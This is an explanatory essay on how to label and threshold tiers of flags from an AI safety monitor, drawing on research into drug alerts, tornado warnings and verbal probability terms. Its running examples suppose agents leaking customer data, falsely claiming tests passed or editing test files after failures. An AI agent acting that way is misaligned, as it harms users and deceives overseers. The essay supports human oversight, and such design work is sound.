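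In most of these experiments, people could only act on an alert or ignore it, whereas a reviewer of AI flags can open the transcript. Wiczorek and Manzey's 2014 experiment included a version with a "check" button that showed whether the container was faulty. With the binary system, people checked 92% of alarms. With the likelihood system, they checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of top-tier alarms, and repaired the rest without checking. Errors fell sharply with both systems, and the likelihood system no longer led to fewer errors than the binary one, but its users got more of their other work done.

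Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, made checking more burdensome and found no benefit of likelihood alarms over binary ones. So the experimental case for tiers is weaker than the response rates suggest for people who can investigate. But these participants could still check almost everything if they chose to. A team that can open only a small fraction of its flags needs a basis for choosing among them, which a binary alarm doesn't provide.

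### Drug alerts and the hard stop

Hospitals have used tiers on a much larger scale, in the alerts that ordering software shows when a doctor orders a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes. These tiers grade how severe the interaction is rather than how likely a real problem is, so they are better evidence of how to present tiers than of how to define them.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for interactions, only one of which displayed alerts in tiers. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at the tiered site and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%.

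Acceptance at level 1 is 100% because the software allows nothing else, so the figure has little to do with how doctors read the label. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes the same kind of tiers in outpatient clinics. At level 1, a hard stop keeps the doctor from continuing without giving up one of the two drugs. At level 2, the doctor may keep both drugs but has to give a reason. Level 3 alerts are informational and require no response.

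The moderately severe alerts are better evidence, because the doctor could override them. Paterno and colleagues report that doctors accepted 29% of these at the tiered site and 10% at the other. But the labels may not explain even this difference. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on the comparison, suggests that doctors at the tiered site had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. In the outpatient clinics, 77% of the 16,603 alerts were level 3 and interrupted nobody, while only 73 were level 1. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways, since doctors were not randomly assigned to the two systems.

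Simply removing a tier does less. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore showed "intermediate" and "severe" interactions in the same pop-up window, font and colour. In 2014 it turned off the intermediate ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after, mainly for orders that triggered a single alert. Interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that staff accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

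That small rise doesn't prove that staff paid more attention, because the hospital couldn't separate the two severities in the earlier data. If staff had always accepted about 4% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have raised the average by a similar amount. With fewer alerts overall, staff still accepted the same share of duplicate-drug warnings as before, 7.7%, and a smaller share of allergy warnings.

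An alarming name doesn't make up for poor alerts either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable. The software looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored relevant facts about the patient. About half of the alerts came from one combination of two kinds of blood thinner, so a better rule for that combination could have improved the whole tier.

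Hospitals also have no standard number of tiers to copy. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus in the literature on how many levels to use or what to call them. The US Veterans Administration had two, "critical" and "significant", while another proposal had five.

### How much harm false alarms do

In laboratory experiments, false alarms make people more likely to ignore the next alert, but how much more depends on the circumstances. Designers therefore may not need to put avoiding false alarms above almost everything else.

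In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. The study had 354 participants, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Treating the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them untreated before a freeze cost $5,000. Some participants got advice from a decision aid. One version recommended treatment 45 times, with 29 false alarms (64%), and another recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). People who got the version with more false alarms followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions.

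The effect and the difference between the two versions were both modest. The 11 extra recommendations were also poor advice in themselves, because only two came before a real freeze, and following all 11 would have cost $11,000 to avoid $10,000 in penalties. Giving people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than removing those false alarms did. It is hard to extrapolate from false-alarm rates of 64% and 68% to a monitor whose flags are 98% false.

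Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Most are false alarms, but ignoring one can be fatal. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares areas of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. However, casualty records don't show whether people died because they had stopped believing the warnings.

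Surveys that ask people how they respond to warnings have given conflicting results about the effect of false alarms. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted how residents responded to warnings, but didn't predict what they believed the rate to be. People also disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that the actual rate didn't predict protective action in the southeastern United States. Residents there thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) called the research on warning accuracy and public response "incomplete and inconclusive" in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, and the 2019 survey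 hasn't settled the matter.

Reviewers of AI flags probably resemble the laboratory participants more than the residents. Residents may hear a few tornado warnings a year and never learn how close the storm came, while a reviewer opens dozens of flags in a week and sees how each turns out. The laboratory participants learned how far to trust each tier through similar practice. The cry-wolf effect is therefore a serious concern for a monitor, though its size can't be estimated from the tornado data.

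Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but also means missing more real events. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters have adopted a higher threshold for tornado warnings, and they now miss more storms and give people less time to take cover. Whether fewer false alarms are worth this depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

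### Calculate the thresholds from costs

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work through this calculation for Aesop's shepherd boy. Suppose six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, whenever they run to the flock, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. Responding to a shout costs $60 and ignoring a real wolf costs $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he follows this rule perfectly, as many as nine in ten of his shouts may be false, and the villagers should still come.

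The rule for opening a flag has the same form. A review is worthwhile when *p* > *C* / *L*, where *p* is the chance that the flag is real, *C* is the cost of a review, and *L* is the loss if nobody catches the problem.

If a review costs $20 and a missed problem costs $2,000, the cut-off is 1%. That holds only if the review prevents the whole loss. If the agent has already done half the damage by the time someone looks, the cut-off doubles to 2%.

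Applied to the monitor in the running example, the rule gives these values for each review, before and after real problems become ten times rarer:

| | Tier A | Tier B | Tier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision before | 60% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Average loss prevented by a $20 review | $1,200 | $100 | $4 |
| Precision after | 13% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Average loss prevented by a $20 review | $260 | $10 | $0.40 |

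At first, tiers A and B are worth reviewing in full. Their 600 reviews cost $12,000 and prevent $170,000 in losses, a net benefit of $158,000. Reviewing tier C as well would cost another $100,000 and prevent only $20,000 in losses. With a binary alarm, the company would have reviewed all 5,600 flags, because their average precision of 1.7% would have been above the cut-off. The net benefit would have been $78,000, about half of what the company gets with tiers.

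After the drop, tier B falls below the cut-off and only tier A is still worth reviewing. With a binary alarm, the average flag would have a 0.17% chance of being real, so under the rule the company would open no flags. It would miss the six problems in tier A, which it could find with 46 reviews costing $920.

Tier C is still worth sampling, because a change in the agents or the monitor could make its flags more accurate without anyone noticing. If reviewers open 300 tier C flags at random and none is real, the company can be about 95% confident that the tier's precision is below 1%. That costs $6,000, so it makes sense as an occasional check.

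The rule also implies that the threshold between "review" and "sample" should be the score at which an individual flag has a 1% chance of being real. A tier's precision is an average, and the flags just above its lower threshold are usually less likely to be real than those near its top. Tier B could average 5% while its lowest-scoring flags are real only 0.3% of the time, and reviewing those would lose money, as the 11 extra recommendations did in the road experiment. Finding the right score requires calibration data. Without enough of it, a company can at best measure precision in narrow bands of scores and adjust the threshold.

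Probability matching is especially costly when the cut-off is this low. The students' two errors were equally bad, so their cut-off was 50% and it made sense to ignore most weak warnings. A reviewer who matched the same way would open about one in 20 tier B flags, or 25 out of 500, and find one or two of the 25 real problems. Missing the rest would cost the company over $45,000, while opening the other 475 flags would cost $9,500. Telling reviewers to open every tier B flag is safer than using a label that leaves the choice to them.

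Roulston and Smith also consider what to do if people can't be persuaded to respond. Their model lets the share of people who act on a warning, *q*, rise with the threshold *w*, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. In the simplest version *q* equals *w*, and every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. The average cost, as a fraction of the possible loss, is then

½ + *w* × *c* × (1 − *w*) − *w* × (1 − *w*²) / 2

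where *c* is the ratio *C* / *L*. When *c* is close to zero, this cost is lowest at *w* = 1/√3, or about 58%. The ordinary rule would put the threshold near zero. In a version with a ratio of 1% and people who are only mildly put off by false alarms, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half.

These results depend on assumed response curves, since Roulston and Smith had no measurements of how people's compliance changes. Raising the threshold also helps less in conditions closer to those of an AI monitor, saving less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. An employer can also assign reviews as part of the job, which a weather service can't do with the public. It makes more sense to keep the 1% cut-off for reviews and check that reviewers open the flags than to set a stricter threshold and miss the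 problems in tier B.

The number of tiers a scheme needs depends largely on the actions available, because each action has its own cut-off. Suppose the company can also pause an agent until someone has looked at the flag. If a pause costs $500 in lost work and prevents $1,000 of further damage when the problem is real, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem is above 50%. The company then has boundaries at 50% and 1%, which make three tiers: pause and review, review, and sample. Adding a boundary at 20% wouldn't change what anyone does. The queue can put the more likely flags first by sorting them by score, without giving reviewers another word to learn.

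After the tenfold drop, tier A's 13% still justifies a review but no longer justifies a pause, and tier B moves from review to sampling. The company can either change the instruction for each tier or move the thresholds. If it does neither, agents will pause for tier A flags even though 87% are false, and the company will spend about $9,600 reviewing tier B to prevent $5,000 in losses.

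## Choose the words, and decide whether to add numbers

In March 1951 the American intelligence services concluded in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw such estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds this meant. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

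A label on a flag can hide the same disagreement. In the previous section's example, pausing an agent was worthwhile when the chance of a real problem was above 50%. A reviewer who took "serious possibility" to mean 80% would pause the agent, while a colleague who took it to mean 20% would let it run, and both would think they had followed the instructions.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first tried to solve this by listing 11 phrases and attaching odds to each. The distinctions turned out finer than the intelligence could support, so they began again from the numbers and kept only five bands:

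| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

"Possible" has no band of its own. Kent wanted writers to save it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to modify it with words like "serious" or "remotely". He admitted that many people also use it for a fairly low chance, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%. A reader who sees "possible" on a flag therefore can't tell whether it means "we can't tell" or "probably not".

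Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted the project. They thought a writer on such matters could convey only a general impression. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a word's precise meaning however carefully the writer has chosen it. Kent conceded the point but deplored it. Later experiments have mostly confirmed that readers miss the precise meaning, but have also found a partial remedy that Kent's colleagues didn't try in 1951.

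### What readers make of the words

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark followed up Kent's work by surveying 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They gave a percentage for each of 41 expressions, and Wark counted an expression's meaning as agreed if at least 70% of the answers were within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" met this standard, with 90% of the analysts close to their most common answer of 75%. The analysts' most common answer for "possibly" was 50%, but only about half of them were near it, so it fell short. The policy officers, whose work involved reading estimates, tended to give lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them.

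Later studies found the same problem with "possible". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people who use Scottish avalanche forecasts gave it an average of 35%, but their answers for the study's three terms covered almost the whole probability scale. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark that pools 20 older studies of human readers. The benchmark's average for "possible" is about 37%, but the answers cluster near zero and near 50%, so few readers gave an answer close to the average.

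| Word | Typical readings |
|---|---|
| Possible | 50% (Wark, for "possibly"); 37% (the benchmark in Petridis and colleagues); 35% (avalanche forecast users) |
| Probable | 75% among analysts and 70% among policy officers (Wark, for "probably") |
| Likely | 70% (Wark); 59% (avalanche forecast users) |
| Suspected | Not tested in these studies |
| Confirmed | Not tested in these studies |

The two gaps matter because "suspected" and "confirmed" are among the most common words on flags. At least a fifth of the analysts in Wark's study refused to put a number on "reportedly", presumably because it describes where a claim came from rather than how likely it is. Readers may likewise not treat "suspected" and "confirmed" as probabilities when the words describe the status of the evidence. A designer who wants them to stand for a probability should first ask some reviewers what number they would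 give each word.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether people read likelihood terms as they are officially defined. They used the terms of the IPCC, the climate panel whose scale defines "very likely" as a chance above 90%. At the University of Illinois, 223 paid volunteers read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability that the scientists meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

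The volunteers were in four groups. One saw only the words. Another also saw the IPCC's table of definitions and could reopen it at any time. The other two saw a numerical range next to the word in every sentence, and one of these groups saw ranges narrower than the official ones.

Without a range in the sentence, a quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. The median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", though "very unlikely" officially means less than 10%. Having the table available helped only a little. The share of people whose lowest and highest values both lay inside the official range rose from 6% to 14%, averaged over the four main terms. People in both groups made nearly two ordering mistakes on average, such as giving "very unlikely" a higher chance than "unlikely".

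Wintle and colleagues report similar results from a survey that the same team published in 2012. People's average estimate was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely", a gap of only ten points between words with opposite meanings. The table of definitions made little difference, as about 21% of the estimates agreed with the official ranges when people didn't have it and 19% when they did.

Readers' estimates are nearly always closer to 50% than the writers intended, probably partly because of arithmetic. If a word means "above 90%", a confused reader can guess up to 90 points too low but only 10 too high, so scattered answers average out nearer the middle even if no reader favors the middle. This badly distorts how people read tiers with low precision. If reviewers read "very unlikely" as 33% on a tier B flag, which has a 5% chance of being real, they overestimate that chance more than sixfold.

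### What else changes the reading

A word's meaning also depends on the event it describes. The 2025 review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that people read the same word as a higher chance when the event is common than when it is rare. When researchers control for how common the events are, people read the word as a higher chance for events with worse consequences.

Suppose a monitor uses "likely" to flag both an agent skipping a test, which happens every day, and an agent stealing the customer database, which almost never happens. A reviewer might read "likely" as a lower chance for the theft because thefts are rare, or as a higher chance because a theft would be so much worse. The most serious events are usually the rarest, so these two distortions will often oppose each other, and a designer can't predict which will be stronger.

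Adjusting for rarity makes sense only if the label gives the monitor's raw score, because a tier's precision already takes the base rate into account. If a reviewer knows that 60% of tier A flags are real and lowers that estimate because theft is rare, they count the rarity twice, unless tier A is less precise for theft than for other problems. The designer can check by measuring the tier's precision separately for each kind of problem.

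Readers' beliefs also affect how they interpret these terms, at least on divisive subjects. Wintle and colleagues note that in the climate surveys of 2012 and 2014, people's readings of the terms correlated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. However, the 2009 experiment showed no consistent pattern of this kind, and Wintle and colleagues found no link between people's political orientation and their best estimates when the sentences came from intelligence reports. Reviewers who work for an AI developer may well have strong opinions about how trustworthy its models are, so one could read "possible deception" as 10% and another as 60%, although none of these studies tested this.

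The word "deception" in that example is also vague. In the 2009 experiment, people read "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. Budescu and colleagues suggest that readers confuse doubt about whether something happened with doubt about what the words cover. The wording "Possible false claim that the tests passed" leaves a reviewer in doubt only about whether it happened.

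### Why "unlikely" and "a small chance" lead to different actions

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw attention to opposite outcomes, which researchers call directionality. For example, "It is unlikely that the agent leaked the file, because..." calls for a reason to think it didn't, such as an empty folder, while "There is a small chance that the agent leaked the file, because..." calls for a reason to think it did, such as a connection to an unknown server.

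The difference affects what people choose. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would work as when they read that this was "quite uncertain". A control group assigned the same probability to both phrases.

The IPCC uses "unlikely" for outcomes with less than a 33% chance, such as a very large rise in sea level. In research published in *Nature Climate Change*, psychologist Marie Juanchich found that the word frames these outcomes negatively and that people associate it with phrases they use in conversation to disagree or express doubt (Euronews, 2025). According to the research, the IPCC's wording may unintentionally erode trust in science. A reader could easily take "a large rise is unlikely" to mean that scientists doubt the research behind it, when they only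 meant that the probability is low.

Direction matters especially for a monitor, because flags like those in tier B are worth opening even though most are false. "Unlikely to be a real leak" describes such a flag fairly, but it gives the reviewer a reason to close it. "Small chance of a real leak" is equally true and suits the instruction to open it. On Kent's scale the same flag would be "almost certainly not" a leak, which gives the reviewer even more reason to close it.

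Most natural phrases for a 5% chance emphasize either that something may be true or that it probably isn't, so a designer who wants a phrase usually has to pick one emphasis. Choosing a phrase for its effect could be seen as manipulation, but it seems reasonable to choose one that agrees with the instruction, provided that the alert also gives the number and the reviewer can judge whether the instruction makes sense.

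Another disadvantage of negative phrases is that people agree less about what they mean. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed the 2009 data and found that estimates for "very unlikely" were more scattered than those for "very likely", and closer to 50%. In three of the four groups, about a quarter of the volunteers thought that "very unlikely" could mean a chance above 80%. Some had probably taken a sentence to mean its opposite, since several contained double negatives, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Smithson and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the effect came from the double negatives. Wintle and colleagues also found more scatter for negative words, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely", but in their data those estimates weren't closer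 to 50%.

### Put the range next to the word

The best-supported remedy is to print the numerical range in the sentence itself. In the 2009 experiment, this lowered the median estimate for "unlikely" from 33% to 24%, and for "very unlikely" from 33% to 17%. It worked only partly, because the sentence defined "very unlikely" as less than 10%. Half of the volunteers still put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, down from 64%. Printing narrower ranges also narrowed the ranges people gave. For "very likely", the typical gap between a person's lowest and highest values fell from 23 points to 11.

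*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger test that Budescu and his colleagues published in 2014, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. One group could consult the table of definitions, while the other saw the range next to each term. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the ranges brought the estimates closer to the official definitions and made the terms' meanings more similar across languages. According to Wintle and colleagues, the average share of estimates that agreed with the guidelines rose from 27% to 40%.

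That still leaves 60% in disagreement, perhaps partly because of the IPCC's definitions. The official range for "likely" includes all of "very likely", but most people would assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" begins.

Wintle and colleagues therefore used the US intelligence services' scale, whose ranges don't overlap. For example, "very unlikely" is 5% to 20% and "likely" is 55% to 80%. They showed 924 people eight statements from intelligence reports in one of four formats, and asked for the lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant. They measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone answered 1% to 15% for "very unlikely", the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

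| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up did little, partly because many people ignored them. Just under half opened the table, and those who did looked at it for only about two of the eight statements. Just under half used the pop-up, although the instructions mentioned it. Even among people who used these aids, the overlap rose only to 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up. A company that explains its tiers in a manual, or in a legend that opens on request, should expect most reviewers to use their own definitions most of the time.

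These experiments have a weakness as evidence for brackets. Participants had to give a number while looking at a sentence that contained the answer, so the test partly measured whether they copied it. They didn't have to act. Participants in the road-ice experiment in the previous section did, and they made better decisions when they knew the probability of freezing. This supports adding a number, but the experiment tested exact probabilities in a forecast, not ranges in brackets.

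Another remedy is to define the words the way readers already understand them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales from people's everyday use of the words. Readers understood these better than the official scales of the IPCC and of the American and British intelligence services. In one test that Budescu describes, the researchers set the boundaries using American answers and tried them on Australian and British readers. About 40% of these readers' interpretations matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

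This improvement is about as large as the one from printing ranges, and it takes up no space on the screen. But some of it comes from using wider definitions, which are easier to agree with. Ordinary readers use "very likely" and "very unlikely" for much wider ranges than the IPCC does. Wider definitions also make it harder for writers to describe extreme probabilities. Tier B flags are 25 times as likely to be real as tier C flags (5% against 0.2%), but most people would call both "very unlikely". People also read "almost no chance" as a higher probability than the US scale intends. It is hard to find an everyday phrase that would reliably separate the two tiers, so the designer needs a number for at least one of them.

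### "Common" and "rare" side effects

Regulators give ordinary words a technical meaning in European medicine leaflets, where a "common" side effect affects 1% to 10% of patients and a "rare" one affects 0.01% to 0.1%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes a study of 120 patients who took statins, which are cholesterol drugs. Those who read "common" estimated the chance of the side effect at 34.2% on average, while those who read the equivalent number estimated it at 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%.

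Patients who took "rare" to mean 18% overestimated the risk by a factor of at least 180. Giving the number helped greatly, but the estimate of 2.1% was still more than 20 times the top of the official range, so people also struggle with very small numbers. This may be partly because a few very high answers raised the average.

The overestimates appear across different groups of people. In four experiments covered by the review, with more than 750 people in total, words led to substantially higher estimates than numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pools studies of many medical terms and reports that people read "rare" as 10% on average. *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events* surveyed 939 American adults about side effects of the COVID-19 vaccine. Compared with numbers, words raised the perceived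 risk of fever by 27 percentage points, but of headache, fatigue and inflammation of the heart by only about 5 points.

A monitor's designer could make the same mistake by defining "possible" as 1% to 10% in a specification that reviewers rarely read. Even if the tier were well calibrated, reviewers would still expect a third to a half of the flags to be real. After finding that 19 in 20 are false, they could reasonably conclude that the monitor doesn't work, even though it is performing as specified.

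The form of the number can also matter. According to the review of leaflets, some readers may understand natural frequencies, such as "5 in 100", more accurately than percentages. In a study of 187 people, absolute frequencies improved accuracy for two of four side effects and made people more satisfied with the information. For a flag, "1 in 20 flags like this one is real" also makes clear that the 5% refers to similar flags.

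### When an AI model chooses the word

A language model may write the flag, as when Claude adds one-sentence explanations to its self-assessments, and models don't always use these words as people do. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to give a probability for each of 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but they gave "possible" an average of 51%, while people gave it 37%. Most models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable". The test included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, so a company would need to repeat it on the model it uses.

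The number a model attaches to a word doesn't show how often the model is right when it uses that word. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human readings of 115 expressions and used them to score models' answers to test questions. The human readings often helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but for GPT-4o on one set of mathematics problems, they did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues then calculated new values for the words from how often each model was right when it used them. These values worked better.

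A simpler solution for a monitor is to have the model produce the score and describe the evidence, and have ordinary software choose the tier's label from a fixed list. The model's instructions should also rule out probability words in its explanation. Otherwise a reviewer may see "small chance (5%)" in the label and "the agent likely leaked data" in the sentence below it.

### The case for words, for numbers and for both

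Budescu notes that most people prefer to express doubt in words, and avoid precise numbers because these can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. That concern is justified for a new monitor. Suppose reviewers have checked 12 flags in a tier and 3 were real. The label "25%" would look like a measurement, but with so few flags the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Experts who would never settle on one figure can also agree on a word. But vague words often convey much more doubt than the writer has. Budescu and colleagues found it hard to believe that any climate scientist meant less than 70% by "very likely", yet a quarter of their volunteers read it as less than that.

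Numbers let people compare flags from different monitors and multiply the chance of a problem by the loss it would cause. They also let people check whether a label is wrong. If a tier is labeled 5% and reviewers find 60 real problems in 500 flags, or 12%, the label is wrong, but no count could show that "possible" was wrong. A number is only as reliable as its source, though. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people's intuitive numerical estimates are poorly calibrated and tend to be overconfident, so a reviewer's own guess of "70%" may be no better than "likely". A tier's precision, the share of its flags that turn out to be real problems, is more reliable because it comes from counting. If reviewers find 25 real problems in 500 flags, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%, which is accurate enough for most decisions about reviews.

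People who are used to words may dislike numbers at first. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in which analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit added figures such as "1/10" after phrases such as "very unlikely". The analysts initially resisted, partly because the figures might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the figures and paid more attention to their judgements.

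Using both a word and a number gives each reader the form they prefer, and it has the best results in the experiments on agreement. It takes more space, and readers may still go by the word instead of the number. Even with the range in brackets, participants in Wintle and colleagues' study read "likely" as a higher chance than the US scale specifies. If the word and the number don't match in tone, as in "possible (5%)", a hurried reader may remember only the word. It is therefore best to give a tier with a measured precision both a number and a word whose ordinary meaning fits it, and to use neither for a tier whose precision hasn't been measured.

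### One flag in three versions

Suppose the monitor in the running example puts a session in tier B because an agent may have sent customer data to an outside address. There is about a 5% chance that the agent did, which is high enough to make the session worth opening at the example's costs.

| Version | Text of the flag |
|---|---|
| Words | Possible leak of customer data |
| Number | Leak of customer data: 5% |
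| Both | Small chance (about 5%) that the agent sent customer data outside the company |

If the flag has no number, the reviewer will probably overestimate the chance of a leak. People usually read "possible" as 35% to 50%, which is seven to ten times the true rate, and the seriousness of a leak could push their estimate higher. The reviewer will rightly open the flag, but may stop opening flags like it after a few dozen false ones.

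The bare number can lead to different mistakes. A reviewer might take 5% to be the chance of a leak, the monitor's score or the share of the data that leaked. Even a reviewer who correctly reads it as a chance may close the flag because 5% sounds negligible.

The combined version makes clear what the 5% refers to, but someone in a hurry may stop reading at "small chance". A careful reader could think the monitor had calculated 5% for this particular session, when it is the average for the tier. "About 1 in 20 flags in this tier is real" would prevent that misunderstanding, but someone has to keep the figure up to date. After the tenfold drop in real problems, it should be 1 in 200.

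## Make the order of the tiers plain: lessons from weather warnings

A reviewer who doesn't know a tier's precision can still use a queue sensibly if they know which tier ranks highest. In the running example, a reviewer with time for 100 flags finds 60 real problems by opening all of tier A, but only about five if they mistake tier B for the top tier and open 100 of its flags instead. A label therefore has to show at least where its tier ranks.

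Weather alerts are a good test of this because forecasters have sent the public graded alerts for decades, and researchers have asked thousands of people what the grades mean.

### Watch, warning and advisory

The American National Weather Service's *NWS Hazard Simplification Project* defines the four terms that the service uses in its alerts:

| Term | Kind of event | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
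| Watch | Threatens life or property | Possible |
| Warning | Threatens life or property | Happening or about to happen |
| Advisory | Less serious than for a warning | Happening or about to happen |
| Special weather statement | Less serious or shorter than for an advisory | Happening or about to happen |

Watches, warnings and advisories differ in both certainty and severity, so they don't form a single ranking. A warning ranks above a watch because the event is more certain, and above an advisory because the event is more serious. Neither a watch nor an advisory clearly ranks above the other, because a watch is for a more serious but less certain event. The everyday meanings of "watch" and "warning" don't help much either, since both suggest looking out for something.

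Survey results vary on how many people know the terms. Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues, in *Colorful Language*, cite one study in which more than 90% of participants understood tornado warnings, and others in which the figure was as low as 47% in some regions and racial groups. Newsweek describes a survey of 679 people in Tennessee, Missouri, Arkansas and Mississippi, half of whom couldn't define a tornado warning accurately. Forecasters issue a warning when someone has seen a tornado or radar indicates one. Only 11% of participants knew both criteria, and 35% knew one. Many mistook a warning for a watch, which is dangerous because they could carry on as normal while a tornado approaches.

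Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers ask. Ernst and colleagues described an alert and had people choose between "watch", "warning" and "do not know", so anyone who guessed between the first two had an even chance of being right. Defining a term from memory is harder, and it is closer to what a reviewer does when a flag shows a word without explaining it.

According to the National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification*, "advisory" is the least understood of the alert terms, and people often confuse it with "watch". In 2021 the service decided to drop "advisory" and "special weather statement" no earlier than 2024, and it later postponed the change to 2025 at the earliest, according to its *Hazard Simplification Project*. Only "watch" and "warning" would remain as alert terms. For lesser hazards, the headline would describe the weather, as in "Heat index values up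 to 100F until 4PM", an example from the service's *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language*.

The change is incomplete. The service renamed its heat watches and warnings in March 2025, but that June two of its Alaska offices began to issue heat advisories in place of special weather statements, even though the service plans to drop both terms. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Watch, advisory, warning* (2026) still explained all three terms in August, and the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-62* (2026), from September, still lists advisories among the service's alerts.

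A monitor could use the same idea for its lowest tier. A flag such as "Agent edited a test file after the test failed twice" gives a reviewer something to judge and can't be mistaken for a higher or lower tier.

### Five words for storm risk

The Storm Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service, publishes a daily map called the convective outlook, which shows where severe thunderstorms and tornadoes may occur. Its five risk categories, from lowest to highest, are marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high.

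In 2019 Ernst and colleagues asked 3,006 American adults to rank these words. The sample matched the adult population in age, sex, race and region. Participants saw the words in random order and without the map. These were their four most common answers:

| Order, from lowest to highest risk | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Slight, marginal, moderate, enhanced, high | 16.8% |
| Marginal, slight, moderate, enhanced, high | 12.3% |
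| Slight, marginal, enhanced, moderate, high | 7.5% |
| Marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate, high (official) | 6.8% |

Five words can be arranged in 120 ways, so a person guessing would get the official order right less than 1% of the time. Participants did better than chance, and more than 60% put "high" at the top, but their most common answer reversed both of the other pairs. A person who ranks "enhanced" above "moderate" will relax when the forecast rises from "enhanced" to "moderate".

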